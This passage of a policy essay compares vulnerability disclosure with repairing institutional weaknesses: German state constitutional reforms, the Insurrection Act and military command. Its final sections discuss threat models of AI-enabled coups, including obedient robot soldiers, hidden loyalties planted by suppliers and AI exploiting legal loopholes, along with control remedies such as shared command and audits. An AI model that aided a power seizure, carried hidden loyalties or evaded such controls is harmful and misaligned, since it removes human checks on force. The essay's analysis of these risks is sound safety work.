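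Germany made this repair before it had a crisis of its own, unlike the United States and Australia. An example abroad seems to have prompted it, as a crisis usually does. The repair also came just in time, because after the federal election of February 2025 no two-thirds majority was possible without either the AfD or the Left party.

Steinbeis now says that a simple majority can no longer manipulate the court's composition, which slightly overstates what the amendment achieved. The amendment stops a simple majority from creating extra seats, but it left the two-thirds rule for electing judges in ordinary law. A simple majority could still lower that threshold and then fill vacancies with its own candidates as they arose.

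Saxony-Anhalt, Thuringia's northern neighbour, also acted before its next election. Members introduced a reform in March 2026, parliament voted for it on 23 April, and it became law on 4 May, four months before polling day. The public part of the process took about two months, less than a 90-day software embargo, though drafting and negotiation would have started earlier. The parties had an election date to work towards and had seen what had happened in Thuringia.

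The same kind of constitutional amendment failed in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. The AfD then came first in that state's election with over 38% of the vote, according to Infokava's *AfD could lead a German state for the first time*. That share gives it more than a third of the seats. An amendment there requires two-thirds of the members, so any new attempt will need the AfD's consent.

#### The AfD's objection

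The AfD objected, with considerable justification, that the reforms were aimed at it. Beck and colleagues called the AfD a clear example of an authoritarian-populist party and wrote their paper because they expected the party to become the largest group. The reforms would have removed a privilege that every previous largest group had held, just as the AfD was about to gain it.

Zillessen answers that the team did not want an "AfD project". It asked how easily anyone could misuse the institutions, and he points out that conservative and left-wing populist politicians can be tempted to do so too. The recommended wording also gives all groups the same right to nominate, and would help the AfD if another party were the largest.

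Both sides can be right, because a law can have fair terms and still be aimed at a particular party. A useful test is whether its supporters would accept the same rule if they expected to come first in the election themselves. The change to how the speaker is elected probably passes, since it only lets a majority choose whom it wants, whereas a rule that barred one party from an office regardless of the votes would fail.

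This dispute has no real equivalent in software, where a vendor patching a flaw does not have to be fair to attackers. A constitutional repair may restrain a lawful party with a large share of the vote, and a hurried change just before an election can look like the very misuse of rules it is supposed to prevent. Early publication at least lets everyone see and debate the reasons for a change before anyone knows who will win.

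### An AfD speaker after all

On 6 September 2026 the AfD won 43.8% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, according to preliminary results in Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt 2026* (2026). That gave it 39 of the 83 seats, three short of a majority. The CDU, which had led the state government, fell from 37.1% to 17.2%.

On 6 October the new parliament elected Tobias Rausch of the AfD as its speaker. He was the party's first speaker in any German state, as Mediafax's *„Cordonul sanitar” din Germania, testat în Saxonia-Anhalt* reports. He received 48 votes in a secret ballot. The AfD and the BSW, which supported him, together had 44 members, so at least four votes came from other groups. Rausch claimed that some or all of these came from the CDU, and the CDU group denied it, according to Berliner Zeitung's *CDU in Sachsen-Anhalt lässt Kurs für Wahl am 8. Dezember offen*.

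In Thuringia the AfD had needed a favourable reading of the rules because most members opposed its candidate. Rausch did not need one, because the AfD and the BSW had more than half of parliament even without the four unexplained votes. The reform that spring could not have prevented this, and a reform that did would have overruled the members' choice. Beck and colleagues had explained two years earlier that procedural repairs stop a minority from getting its way through a trick but do not stop a majority.

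So Rausch's election is not evidence that the reform failed. It is hard to say whether the reform worked, because nobody can observe the tricks it discouraged.

### The vote for premier

The next test was the election of the state's premier, which parliament planned for 8 December 2026. Eva von Angern of the Left party stood against the AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, as Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Siegmund und Angern treten an* reports. On 3 December, Siegmund was still three votes short, according to Kissmann (2026), in *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab*.

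A candidate needs 42 votes in the first or second ballot. If neither ballot produces a winner, parliament has 14 days to vote on whether to dissolve itself, which would lead to a new election. If it decides against that, a third ballot follows at once, and a majority of the votes cast is enough to win.

The BSW had said it would abstain. The CDU has 15 seats, and the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left have eight each, for a total of 39, the same as the AfD. UA.News' *The far-right AdN party has nominated Ulrich Sigmund*, relaying a report by the broadcaster DW, says the law is unclear on what happens if the third ballot is a tie. Constitutional lawyers think parliament would most likely keep voting.

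In 2024, Beck and colleagues had identified a related gap in Thuringia's constitution, which did not make clear whether a sole candidate for premier could win the third ballot with more votes against than in favour. They warned that a premier whose election was being challenged in court could hardly govern, and proposed clearer wording. They also recommended an open vote, because a secret one lets members help a candidate they publicly reject.

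Saxony-Anhalt still elected its speaker by secret ballot, and suspicion about the vote had already changed how the CDU behaved. Its group decided to leave the chamber during the first two ballots so that nobody could accuse its members of secretly voting for Siegmund. This was a rough substitute for an open ballot, since absent members cannot have voted for anyone. It carried little risk in those ballots, because Siegmund needed 42 votes regardless of attendance. But if the CDU also stayed out of a third ballot, his 39 votes would beat the other three parties' 24.

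The plan soon began to lose support. One CDU member, Guido Heuer, announced that he would vote, and others would not say what they would do. Pejakovic (2026) reports in *Siegmund-Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* that the group discussed the matter again on 1 December and postponed its decision. Talks about a candidate from outside the parties had not produced a name by then, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Erster AfD-Ministerpräsident?* (2026).

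If Siegmund wins with votes from other groups, those votes will have put him in office, not a gap in the rules. The secret ballot would only hide who cast them. But if a tie went unresolved, someone could again impose his own reading of an unclear text.

### Training officials

Besides seeking to change the rules, the project held 193 public events by Verfassungsblog's count, including 67 workshops, for groups such as judges, prosecutors, head teachers, teachers and journalists. In the professional training, participants first heard how authoritarian parties had taken over institutions elsewhere. They then worked through cases from their own field to learn where it was vulnerable and what they themselves could do.

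The team also wrote a legal guide for schools. It describes how a hostile government might change the curriculum, and how activists already use online reporting sites to turn teachers' duty of neutrality against them. It then sets out the legal limits and the remedies available to teachers and parents. Because courts can act only when somebody brings a case, the team helped two civil liberties groups start a service offering legal protection against authoritarian misuse of the law.

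None of this required a vote in parliament. Workshops can be held at short notice, no party can veto them, and they directly reach the scattered people who defend a constitution. Steinbeis told the Robert Bosch Stiftung that simply playing through a scenario makes an institution more resilient. He wanted officials to consider, for instance, what they would do if a government ignored a ruling by the highest court.

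That is plausible, but the project's figures do not test it. They count workshops and do not measure whether anyone who attended later refused an improper order or went to court sooner. The clearest benefit is that people in several professions heard about specific dangers in their own work before an election, at a modest cost. Publicity around the scenarios may also have contributed to the quick legal challenge in September 2024, although the CDU had its own lawyers.

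Training is useful against an AI-enabled seizure of power as long as the plan needs people to carry it out. It helps officials recognise an improper order and know what they may do about it, which strengthens the human reluctance that Forethought described.

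## What if the person who should fix the weakness would exploit it?

A private report would normally go to the people Forethought considers most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. A lawyer who notices a gap in emergency law would write to the government, an officer would report up the chain of command, and an engineer at an AI company would tell a manager who answers to the chief executive. Forethought also warns that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of the safeguards meant to stop him.

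A software vendor almost never wants to break into its customers' machines, so someone who finds a flaw can usually assume the vendor would rather fix it than exploit it. That assumption is much less safe for governments, which both defend computers and break into them.

### Flaws that governments keep

An American agency that discovers a flaw in Windows can protect everyone who uses the program by telling Microsoft, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on a foreign government that runs Windows. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the US government's procedure for making this choice. It dates from the Obama administration, but the public first learned how it worked in November 2017, when the Trump administration released the process's charter (The Washington Times, 2017).

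Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), an agency normally has to submit any new flaw that is not publicly known. Officials from about ten departments and agencies, including the Commerce Department, the Defense Department and the CIA, then weigh the case for telling the vendor against that for keeping the flaw secret. They vote if they cannot agree, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The charter favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw, and officials reconsider the flaws they keep once a year. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on electronic communications, acts as the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*.

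The case for keeping some flaws secret is that spies need them. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) recounts that Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, thought such flaws could help against highly capable opponents who might otherwise escape notice. A US Army officer argued in The Cipher Brief that published flaws already go unpatched for up to a decade, so disclosing one more does little for people who never install patches. The officer also doubted that other countries would give up such flaws if the United States did, but thought it would be irresponsible to disclose nothing.

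#### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the way Windows shares files. According to the Washington Post, the agency used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the tool online.

In May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to release them. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. In June, another destructive program, NotPetya, spread through the same Windows weakness. Flashpoint (2017) recalled both attacks when the White House released the charter. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) described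 the release as a response to demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers' leaks.

If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, users would have had years to install the patch before WannaCry instead of two months. Defenders of the process can reply that the victims had not installed the patch that was available. But many people do update eventually, so the extra years would probably have protected a large number of them.

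The attackers had a stolen tool, so they did not need to rediscover the flaw. A secret collection of weaknesses is therefore dangerous even if its owner means well. The same would be true of a justice ministry's confidential file on gaps in the constitution.

Outsiders also have little way to check how the process works in practice. In its first public count, for 2023, the government reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws but did not report how many it had kept. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, describes a growing tension between attack and defence as AI finds flaws faster (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*).

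Still, the process makes agencies with different interests argue. The Commerce Department has reason to want flaws in American software repaired even when the NSA would prefer to exploit them. A similar board would be much less useful for a gap in the limits on presidential power, because all its members would work for the president.

### Laws that require reports to the state

Under Chinese rules that took effect on 1 September 2021, a vendor must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Finders generally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor.

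The state could use the reports for attacks. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued in 2023 that reports reached bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In 2022, Microsoft had suggested that the rules probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws. That is plausible, but a rise after the rules took effect does not show that the hackers got those flaws from the reports.

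An incident from late 2021 shows how the rules affect finders. A researcher at Alibaba Cloud discovered a severe flaw, later called Log4Shell, in widely used open-source software. He privately reported it to the foundation that maintained the software, as coordinated disclosure requires. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it as well.

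On 11 September 2026, the European Union introduced a narrower duty under its Cyber Resilience Act, which applies when a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that organisations supporting open-source software must also report, to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the duty began more than a year before the Act's technical requirements for products.

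Manufacturers will often have to send the warning before they have a patch. The cyberresilienceact.eu article *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls the resulting register a powerful defensive tool and an extraordinary target for attackers. In a 2023 open letter, while the law was still under negotiation, dozens of security specialists said they feared that thieves could steal the reports or that governments could use them for spying, and they asked for an explicit ban on using them to spy. A later EU rule lets authorities delay passing on a sensitive report.

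The European duty is considerably safer than the Chinese one because it covers only flaws that somebody is already exploiting, and it leaves finders free to publish. Early warning may also help other users protect themselves. But some governments may not know about a flaw that an attacker is exploiting, and the duty could reveal it to them. There is little evidence yet on whether the benefits outweigh this risk, because the duty is so new.

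A law requiring people to report institutional weaknesses to the government would create a similar register. If it also banned publication, as the Chinese rules often do, a leader could learn of gaps in the constraints on his power while keeping them secret from everyone else.

### The Insurrection Act

The law normally bars American presidents from using soldiers as police. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which Bloomberg Opinion's *Comment* (2026) describes as a set of statutes enacted between 1792 and 1871. Part of it applies when a state asks for help. According to the text in WSOC-TV's *What is the Insurrection Act?*, another part lets the president send troops without a request whenever he "considers" that obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.

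The Insurrection Act sets no time limit and gives Congress no role once the president has invoked it. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute that campaigns for reform, notes that the law does not define "insurrection" or "rebellion" and that courts have left the decision to the president. Some lawyers think the gap is smaller. *The Insurrection Act, Explained* (Goitein, 2022) calls the power broad but "not a blank check". *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* (Braver and Desai, 2026) argues that the drafting history places substantial limits on the president.

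Much of the limit on presidents' use of the Insurrection Act has come from habit rather than the law's text. No president has invoked it since 1992, or without a governor's request since 1965, according to the Brennan Center's *Antiquated Law Endangering Democracy*. Bloomberg Opinion credits the restraint of presidents or their cabinet members. A president whose advisers always agreed with him, or whose orders went to obedient machines, would meet less resistance.

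#### Six years of proposed reforms

Reformers sought changes to the Insurrection Act well before the latest dispute. *Reforming the Insurrection Act to Guard Against Abuse* (2023) reports that Donald Trump considered using the Act during the 2020 protests, and that several allies urged him to use it to obstruct the transfer of power after he lost that year's election. Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced his first reform bill in 2020. In 2024 a group convened by the American Law Institute wrote that the Act's flaws had "been clear for a long time", according to *Trump Threatens to Invoke the Insurrection Act*, published by Executive Functions.

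Senator Richard Blumenthal tried again in June 2025, after Trump sent troops to Los Angeles under a different law. According to his office's statement, *Blumenthal, Padilla & Schiff Introduce Legislation to Limit Unchecked Presidential Authority*, the bill would make troops a last resort, require Congress's approval for deployments longer than seven days, and let people sue over misuse. The American Law Institute group had proposed a limit of up to 30 days and advised against a new right to sue. *Eliminating the Insurrection Act's Broadest Triggers and Deference* (Braver, 2026) argues that courts should stop deferring to the president altogether. So even people who want the law repaired disagree about who should restrain the president.

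The Senate sent Blumenthal's bill to its Armed Services Committee on 12 June 2025, according to GovInfo's *Insurrection Act of 2025* (2025), and the tracker congress.wiki lists no progress since. No Republican sponsored it. The bill will expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

Democrats will then control both chambers, according to the Associated Press' *Congress returns to a changed Washington after GOP's election wipeout*. They could try to pass a new bill, but Trump could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. In February 2026, Bloomberg Opinion thought such a majority unlikely, and the election has not obviously changed that. *The Latest* reports that after the election, only one House Republican supported impeaching Trump's defence secretary.

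Presidents sometimes sign limits on their own power. Congress widened the Insurrection Act in 2006 over the objections of state governors, and in January 2008 President George W. Bush signed a defence bill that reversed the change. A president might also be more willing to sign a reform that took effect only under the next president. Forethought argues that leaders who cannot know who will hold power later have good reason to support safeguards. A president who expected to stay in office, or to choose his successor, would find this argument less persuasive.

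### Private report or publication?

Whether to report a weakness privately or publish it depends partly on how much the finder trusts the recipient. A small model can show how much trust a private report needs. Let *e* be the chance that the recipient would exploit the weakness if he knew about it, and *k* the chance that he already knows. Let *f* be the chance that publication brings a repair or another effective defence before anyone exploits the weakness.

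Put the harm from a seizure of power by the recipient at 100. Other attackers would do harm *A* if the weakness were public and still open, and a smaller amount *S* if it stayed secret, because a few would find it themselves. Assume that an honest recipient always makes the repair, which is generous to private reporting. The expected harm is then:

- private report: 100*e*;
- publication: (1 − *f*) × (100*e* + *A*);
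- silence: 100*ke* + *S*.

A private report is better than publication when

100*ef* < (1 − *f*) × *A*.

On the left is the harm by the recipient that publication would prevent. On the right is the harm by other attackers that publication would invite. If the left side is larger, the finder should publish. Whether the recipient already knows makes no difference to this choice, because he learns of the weakness either way. It does affect the choice between a private report and silence. The report is better only when

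100*e* × (1 − *k*) < *S*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *k* is 80%, *f* is 50%, *A* is 10 and *S* is 4.

| Chance that the recipient would exploit the weakness | Harm after a private report | Harm after publication | Harm after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 30% | 30 | 20 | 28 |

A private report is best as long as the chance that its recipient would exploit the weakness is below 10%. Above that, publication is best, because it at least gives other people an opportunity to stop the recipient.

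Suppose the recipient probably has not noticed the weakness, so *k* is only 20%. If there is a 30% chance that he would exploit it, the expected harm is 10 for silence, 20 for publication and 30 for a private report. A private report is the worst choice here because it may alert an untrustworthy leader to a weakness he had missed. It is better than silence only if the chance that he would exploit the weakness is below 5%.

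The result depends heavily on how bad a seizure of power would be. Forethought thinks that people who took power with advanced AI might keep it indefinitely. If that raised the harm from 100 to 1,000, a private report would be better than publication only when *e* was below 1%.

*e* will be the hardest number for finders to estimate. Supporters and opponents of a president would probably give very different figures. It may help to consider future holders of the office as well as the present one, since a memo can stay in a government's files for decades. If each of three successive leaders has a 5% chance of being willing to exploit the weakness, the chance that at least one is willing is about 14%.

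The model also treats willingness as fixed. If many possible plotters are opportunists, as Forethought suspects, a report that shows them an easy opening could make them more willing to act. Publishing the weakness might do the same, but it would also alert their opponents.

### Other recipients

A finder who distrusts the government can privately tell someone else. In the example where the president has a 30% chance of being willing to exploit the weakness and a 20% chance of already knowing about it, suppose that telling a legislative committee gives a 25% chance of a repair in time, and that a leak from the committee would be dangerous only if it reached the president. If the chance of such a leak is 10%, the expected harm is 9.3, slightly lower than the 10 for silence. If the chance is 30%, the expected harm rises to 12.9. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a safer recipient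 helps only if it can both keep the secret and help get the weakness repaired.

| Recipient | What it can do | What it cannot do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition party | Draft a repair and, if it controls a chamber, hold hearings | Pass a law over a veto without broad support | Uses the report in a campaign, or keeps the gap for its own time in office |
| Court | Settle what an unclear law means and block unlawful orders | In the United States, act without a case | Has to rely on facts supplied by the government |
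| Inspector general | Investigate and inform the legislature | Change the law | The president dismisses them |
| State government | Sue and restrict its own officials | Change federal law | Provokes a wider conflict |
| Several branches at once | Combine the powers above | Guarantee agreement | Someone leaks |

#### Opposition parties

The opposition has a reason to want to fix gaps in the limits on the governing party's powers, but what it can do about them depends on the last election. In 2025, a finder could have told leading Democrats in Congress about a weakness, but they could not have scheduled hearings on it. *The Latest* reports that many investigations of the Justice Department are likely once Democrats control both chambers.

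Even a hostile majority in Congress cannot make a president obey a law. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, published in War on the Rocks, points out that Congress has to rely on its control of money, its oversight powers and, ultimately, impeachment. An opposition that expects to win the next election may also lose interest in fixing the weakness, since it would then hold the power itself.

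#### Courts and state governments

A private letter to an American judge achieves little, because federal courts decide only actual disputes. Germany's constitutional court can review a law without a dispute if the federal government, a state government or a quarter of the members of the federal parliament asks it to.

The dispute over National Guard troops in Los Angeles shows how long a court can take. In June 2025 Trump took command of 4,000 of California's Guard soldiers, who normally answer to the governor, without invoking the Insurrection Act. California sued, and a judge blocked the deployment, but appeal judges allowed it to continue. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) calls the part of the law they relied on obscure and virtually untested. In December 2025 the Supreme Court adopted a narrower reading of it, and the troops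 were ordered to leave Los Angeles. The same appeal judges ruled in October 2026, by two votes to one, that Trump had exceeded his powers.

The soldiers had been there about six months when the courts settled the main point. In a related case about Portland, judges relied partly on Justice Department data that the department later admitted were false. A court can therefore clarify a law without a president's signature, but perhaps not before someone has exploited the ambiguity.

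The Supreme Court's reading came from a Georgetown University scholar who had argued for it publicly, so it was available to the lawyers and judges when they needed it. They could not have drawn on a confidential memo to the White House. Braver and Desai's research may be useful for the same reason if a president invokes the Insurrection Act.

States can sue, as California did, and pass laws about their own soldiers. Oregon's legislators revived such a bill in February 2026, but it would not have changed the president's powers under the Insurrection Act, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon lawmakers poised to revive bill restricting National Guard deployment* (2026). The legislature's lawyers warned that some disputes under the bill could end in court or even in armed conflict between different troops.

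#### Inspectors general

Inspectors general are watchdogs within American federal agencies. They can demand documents and report to Congress, so an official who has noticed a weakness would naturally go to them.

In August 2019 an intelligence official submitted a complaint to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, alleging that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Atkinson considered the complaint credible and passed it to the acting director of national intelligence, who did not send it on to Congress. In September Atkinson told a House committee that the complaint existed, and the House opened an impeachment inquiry before the end of the month.

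The complaint concerned alleged misconduct rather than a gap in the law, but it shows why a watchdog needs its own route to the legislature. Without one, the report would have stopped at an official who served under the president. The watchdog is also vulnerable to dismissal. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April, and in January 2025 he dismissed about 17 inspectors general in a single night. A federal judge later found the 2025 dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate those dismissed.

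#### Several branches at once

The finder could instead send the same report to leaders of both parties and to an independent watchdog. American law already allows something similar for covert action abroad. In exceptional cases, the president may limit notice to a group that includes eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members from each party on the intelligence committees. The American Law Institute group cited the reporting rules for covert action as a precedent for reforming the Insurrection Act.

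Sending the report to more people raises the risk of a leak. If each of eight recipients independently has a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 34%. In the committee example above, the group would then need about a 45% chance of securing a repair, instead of 25%, for disclosure to be no worse than silence. But if rivals know that they all hold the same report, none of them can quietly suppress it.

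## Does the model fit armed forces?

Armed forces can have both software vulnerabilities and institutional weaknesses. An engineer can patch a mistake in the software that guides a missile, which is a vulnerability like the flaw in sudo. A gap in the rules on who may order the missile's launch is an institutional weakness, and only someone with authority over those rules can close it. The US military has a busy public channel for reports of vulnerabilities, but nothing comparable for weaknesses in command.

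### Reporting flaws in military computers

In 2016 the US Defense Department ran Hack the Pentagon, a short contest in which outsiders looked for flaws in its systems. That October, Defense Secretary Ash Carter signed a memo assigning the department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) to lead a longer-term effort, according to DC3's *VDP 2021 Annual Report*. The permanent programme opened in November.

The programme at first covered only public websites. Since January 2021 it has covered every military information system that the public can reach, according to DC3's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. Finders who report in good faith also get a legal safe harbour, a promise that protects them from punishment. They earn recognition but no cash, according to The Record. In April 2026, for example, the programme honoured a researcher who had found an unprotected interface that exposed usernames and scrambled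 passwords, including those of administrators.

According to DC3's *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026), finders had by then submitted 59,698 reports, and DC3 had processed 33,086 (about 55%) that needed some action. DC3 (2025) counted 4,456 new reports in 2025. A parallel voluntary, confidential programme covers companies that work for the military.

These totals show that a military can invite strangers to look for its flaws and keep doing so for a decade, but they do not measure how quickly the department makes repairs. The department also has a stronger incentive than many vendors to fix flaws, because it uses the systems itself and is harmed directly when someone breaks into them.

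Outsiders can't test most of the computers inside ships, aircraft and missiles because they have no access to them, so the military's own test teams usually find the vulnerabilities.

### What auditors found in weapons

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed tests carried out between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reported that testers routinely found vulnerabilities serious enough to threaten a weapon's mission. The testers took control of systems with fairly simple tools, partly because passwords were poor and communications were unencrypted.

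Operators often failed to notice the testers. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone detecting it. Another rebooted a system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed. On a third system, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it.

The officials in charge of the weapons had a private report and the authority to act on it, as a software vendor would. Yet many told the auditors that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Others dismissed the results as unrealistic because the testers had more information than an enemy would. Test organisations and NSA officials replied that real enemies do not face the limits on time and money that testers do. Defence officials told GAO that a determined enemy could spend months or years on a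 system, but one test team had only 41 hours.

Higher up, the department was already changing its policies. It had issued or revised at least 15 policy and guidance documents since 2014, and its cybersecurity rules explicitly applied to weapons for the first time. Congress had also passed a law in 2015 requiring the department to evaluate the vulnerabilities of each weapon system by the end of 2019. GAO thought it was too early to tell whether any of this had made weapons safer and made no recommendations. The department responded to the draft with technical comments, according to Lygaas.

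GAO's follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), found some progress, including more testing during development. But contractors have to deliver only what their contracts require, and those contracts often left out cybersecurity. Defense Daily reports that three of the five programmes reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements when the department awarded the contract. None of the contracts set cybersecurity criteria for the government to accept a weapon. GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marines write guidance on including cybersecurity requirements in contracts. A senior official told the auditors that standard requirements were hard to write, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon struggles to add cybersecurity to weapon contracts, watchdog finds* (2021).

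Even when the tester and the recipient are on the same side, a private report can achieve little if the officials who receive it do not believe it, or if nobody has paid a contractor to make the repair. The pressure to make repairs came from Congress, which could pass laws, control the budget and send auditors back. No tester could threaten to publish the details of an American missile's vulnerabilities.

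GAO also found a way to inform the public without helping attackers. It named no weapons, used drawings of fictitious ones, and kept some examples deliberately vague. The department checked the text before publication, and GAO planned to give Congress the details in a classified briefing. Project Zero's early notices similarly reveal that a flaw exists without explaining it.

### Who receives a report about command?

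DC3 can send a report about a faulty web server to whoever runs it, but it can do little with a report that a particular order needs no second approval, because no system owner can fix that. In the United States, an officer who notices such a gap can raise it with superiors, an inspector general or Congress.

The Defense Department's inspector general can investigate without the agreement of the officials concerned. But the defence secretary can stop an investigation on national security grounds, in which case the inspector general has to notify Congress. The president can also remove the inspector general, as Trump did in the mass dismissals of January 2025.

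The armed services committees in Congress are better placed to get a gap closed. They can question commanders in private, and they write the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than sixty years, so a repair can go into a law that is likely to pass anyway. Reformers trying to amend the constitution have no such regular opportunity.

Congress can also attach a classified annex, a secret supplement that gives the department instructions. This partly solves the problem that a public bill reveals the weakness it would fix. But voters cannot read the annex, and members who have read it may not discuss it openly. If the department ignores the instructions, the few people who know can do little to raise public pressure. The annex also mostly helps people who already have access to a committee.

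### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles. He asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum later told Hering's story in Harper's magazine.

The training already covered how to confirm that an order came from the president. Hering was asking how he could know that the president was in his right mind, which the procedure could not establish. The Air Force took him off the course and told him that the answer was beyond what a launch officer needed to know. Hering disagreed, and the Air Force then discharged him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He lost his appeal and became a truck driver.

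The Air Force could justify giving Hering another job. Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy believing that officers will launch when ordered, and an officer who wanted to judge the president's sanity first might hesitate. But that does not explain why Hering had to leave the service, and forcing him out gave anyone else with the same doubt a reason to keep quiet.

Hering had done roughly what a finder is supposed to do in coordinated disclosure. He raised the weakness privately inside the institution that had it, and he revealed no secret, since the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons was already public. His instructors could not change the policy, and nobody seems to have passed his question to someone who could. A president can still order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent.

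One case from half a century ago cannot show how the military treats such questions now. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988 forbids reprisals against members of the armed forces who lawfully communicate with Congress or an inspector general. When they speak to their own superiors, it protects only reports of things like lawbreaking, abuse of authority or a specific danger to the public. Hering asked an instructor whether the rules were good enough, without accusing anyone of breaking them, so even today he might be better protected if he put his question to a senator instead.

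The safe harbour for reporting weaknesses in military command is weaker than the one for reporting flaws in military websites. A stranger who finds a website flaw has a simple promise of protection and an address to write to, while an officer with a question like Hering's has to work out which law applies, who counts as a proper recipient and whether any of the answer is classified. Yet the people most likely to notice command weaknesses are serving officers, who could lose their careers by reporting them.

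### When soldiers can no longer refuse

Hering's question mattered because a person had to carry out the launch order. Forethought's main concern about military AI is that fewer such people will remain. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, one of the researchers behind Forethought's report, told Filan that a US president would find it very hard to get soldiers to help in an illegal seizure of power, but that current law might allow robot soldiers that simply obey the president.

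A plot can be much less likely to succeed if it needs many soldiers to cooperate. As a rough illustration, suppose it needs 60, and each has a 95% chance of obeying and warning nobody. If they decide independently, the chance that all 60 do so is about 5%. If 60 identical robots replace them, there is in effect only one decision, which the robots' designers made long before the order came.

Real soldiers do not decide independently. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argued that soldiers facing a coup mainly try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have won. If the announcement is believable, soldiers who oppose the coup may do nothing because each thinks the others support it. Forethought mentions successful coups by 60 troops in Dahomey, now Benin, and by only ten soldiers in Ghana.

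Human refusal is therefore a less dependable safeguard than the calculation suggests, and more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. For the same reason, a plotter would not need to control a whole robot army. Davidson thinks a loyal tenth could be enough if the other nine-tenths were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Automation also makes the two kinds of flaw harder to separate. In GAO's tests, someone who took over a weapon's computer could disable or misuse that weapon, but could not command an army. If robots did most of the fighting and shared much of their software, a small number of vulnerabilities might let an attacker control enough force for a coup, so patching them would also protect constitutional government.

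None of this applies to any armed force today, because no army has robots that can fully replace its soldiers. But Forethought's worry about rushed deployment is reasonable, and the weapons GAO examined show that a military adopted technology faster than it learned to secure it.

### Possible remedies

Forethought proposes several safeguards and admits to significant uncertainty about which rules would work best.

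| Remedy | Danger it addresses | Who could adopt it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that follow the law and refuse illegal orders | A leader gives machines orders that soldiers would refuse | AI developers in their model specs, defence departments in contracts, legislatures by law | Someone has to decide how the system reads an unclear law |
| Shared control, with several officers approving orders and perhaps a judge able to veto them | One person commands enough force for a coup | Defence departments and legislatures | Slower decisions in a war |
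| Several independent suppliers | One supplier builds a hidden loyalty into the whole force | Defence departments | The suppliers may all rely on the same company's AI |
| Outside audits and test attacks | Hidden loyalties, and safeguards that fail under pressure | AI developers, or governments that make audits a condition of purchase | The auditors may have weaker AI than the developer |

The first remedy would have AI systems refuse orders in place of soldiers. This could be an improvement, because a well-designed system would not be influenced by fear of a commander or by which side was winning. But military AI in 2025 was designed to follow instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. Commanders may not trust a machine to overrule them. Forethought also points out that a system trained on the letter of the law might accept a legal loophole that no human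 soldier would take seriously, and that a leader could use powerful AI to search for one.

Shared control is probably the safer place to start because it depends less on the system's judgement. If no single person can direct a large part of the force, a mistake in how the system interprets the law does less damage. Armed forces also have some experience of shared control, since launching an American land-based nuclear missile takes more than one officer.

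Defence departments could write all four remedies into contracts without waiting for a new law. But GAO found in 2021 that one department often left basic cybersecurity out of its contracts, and such a department could easily forget to specify whose orders a robot must refuse. It would also need to specify how it will test the refusal before accepting delivery, and every contract GAO reviewed lacked this kind of provision. Adding the requirement later would probably cost more and make it easier for the supplier to resist.

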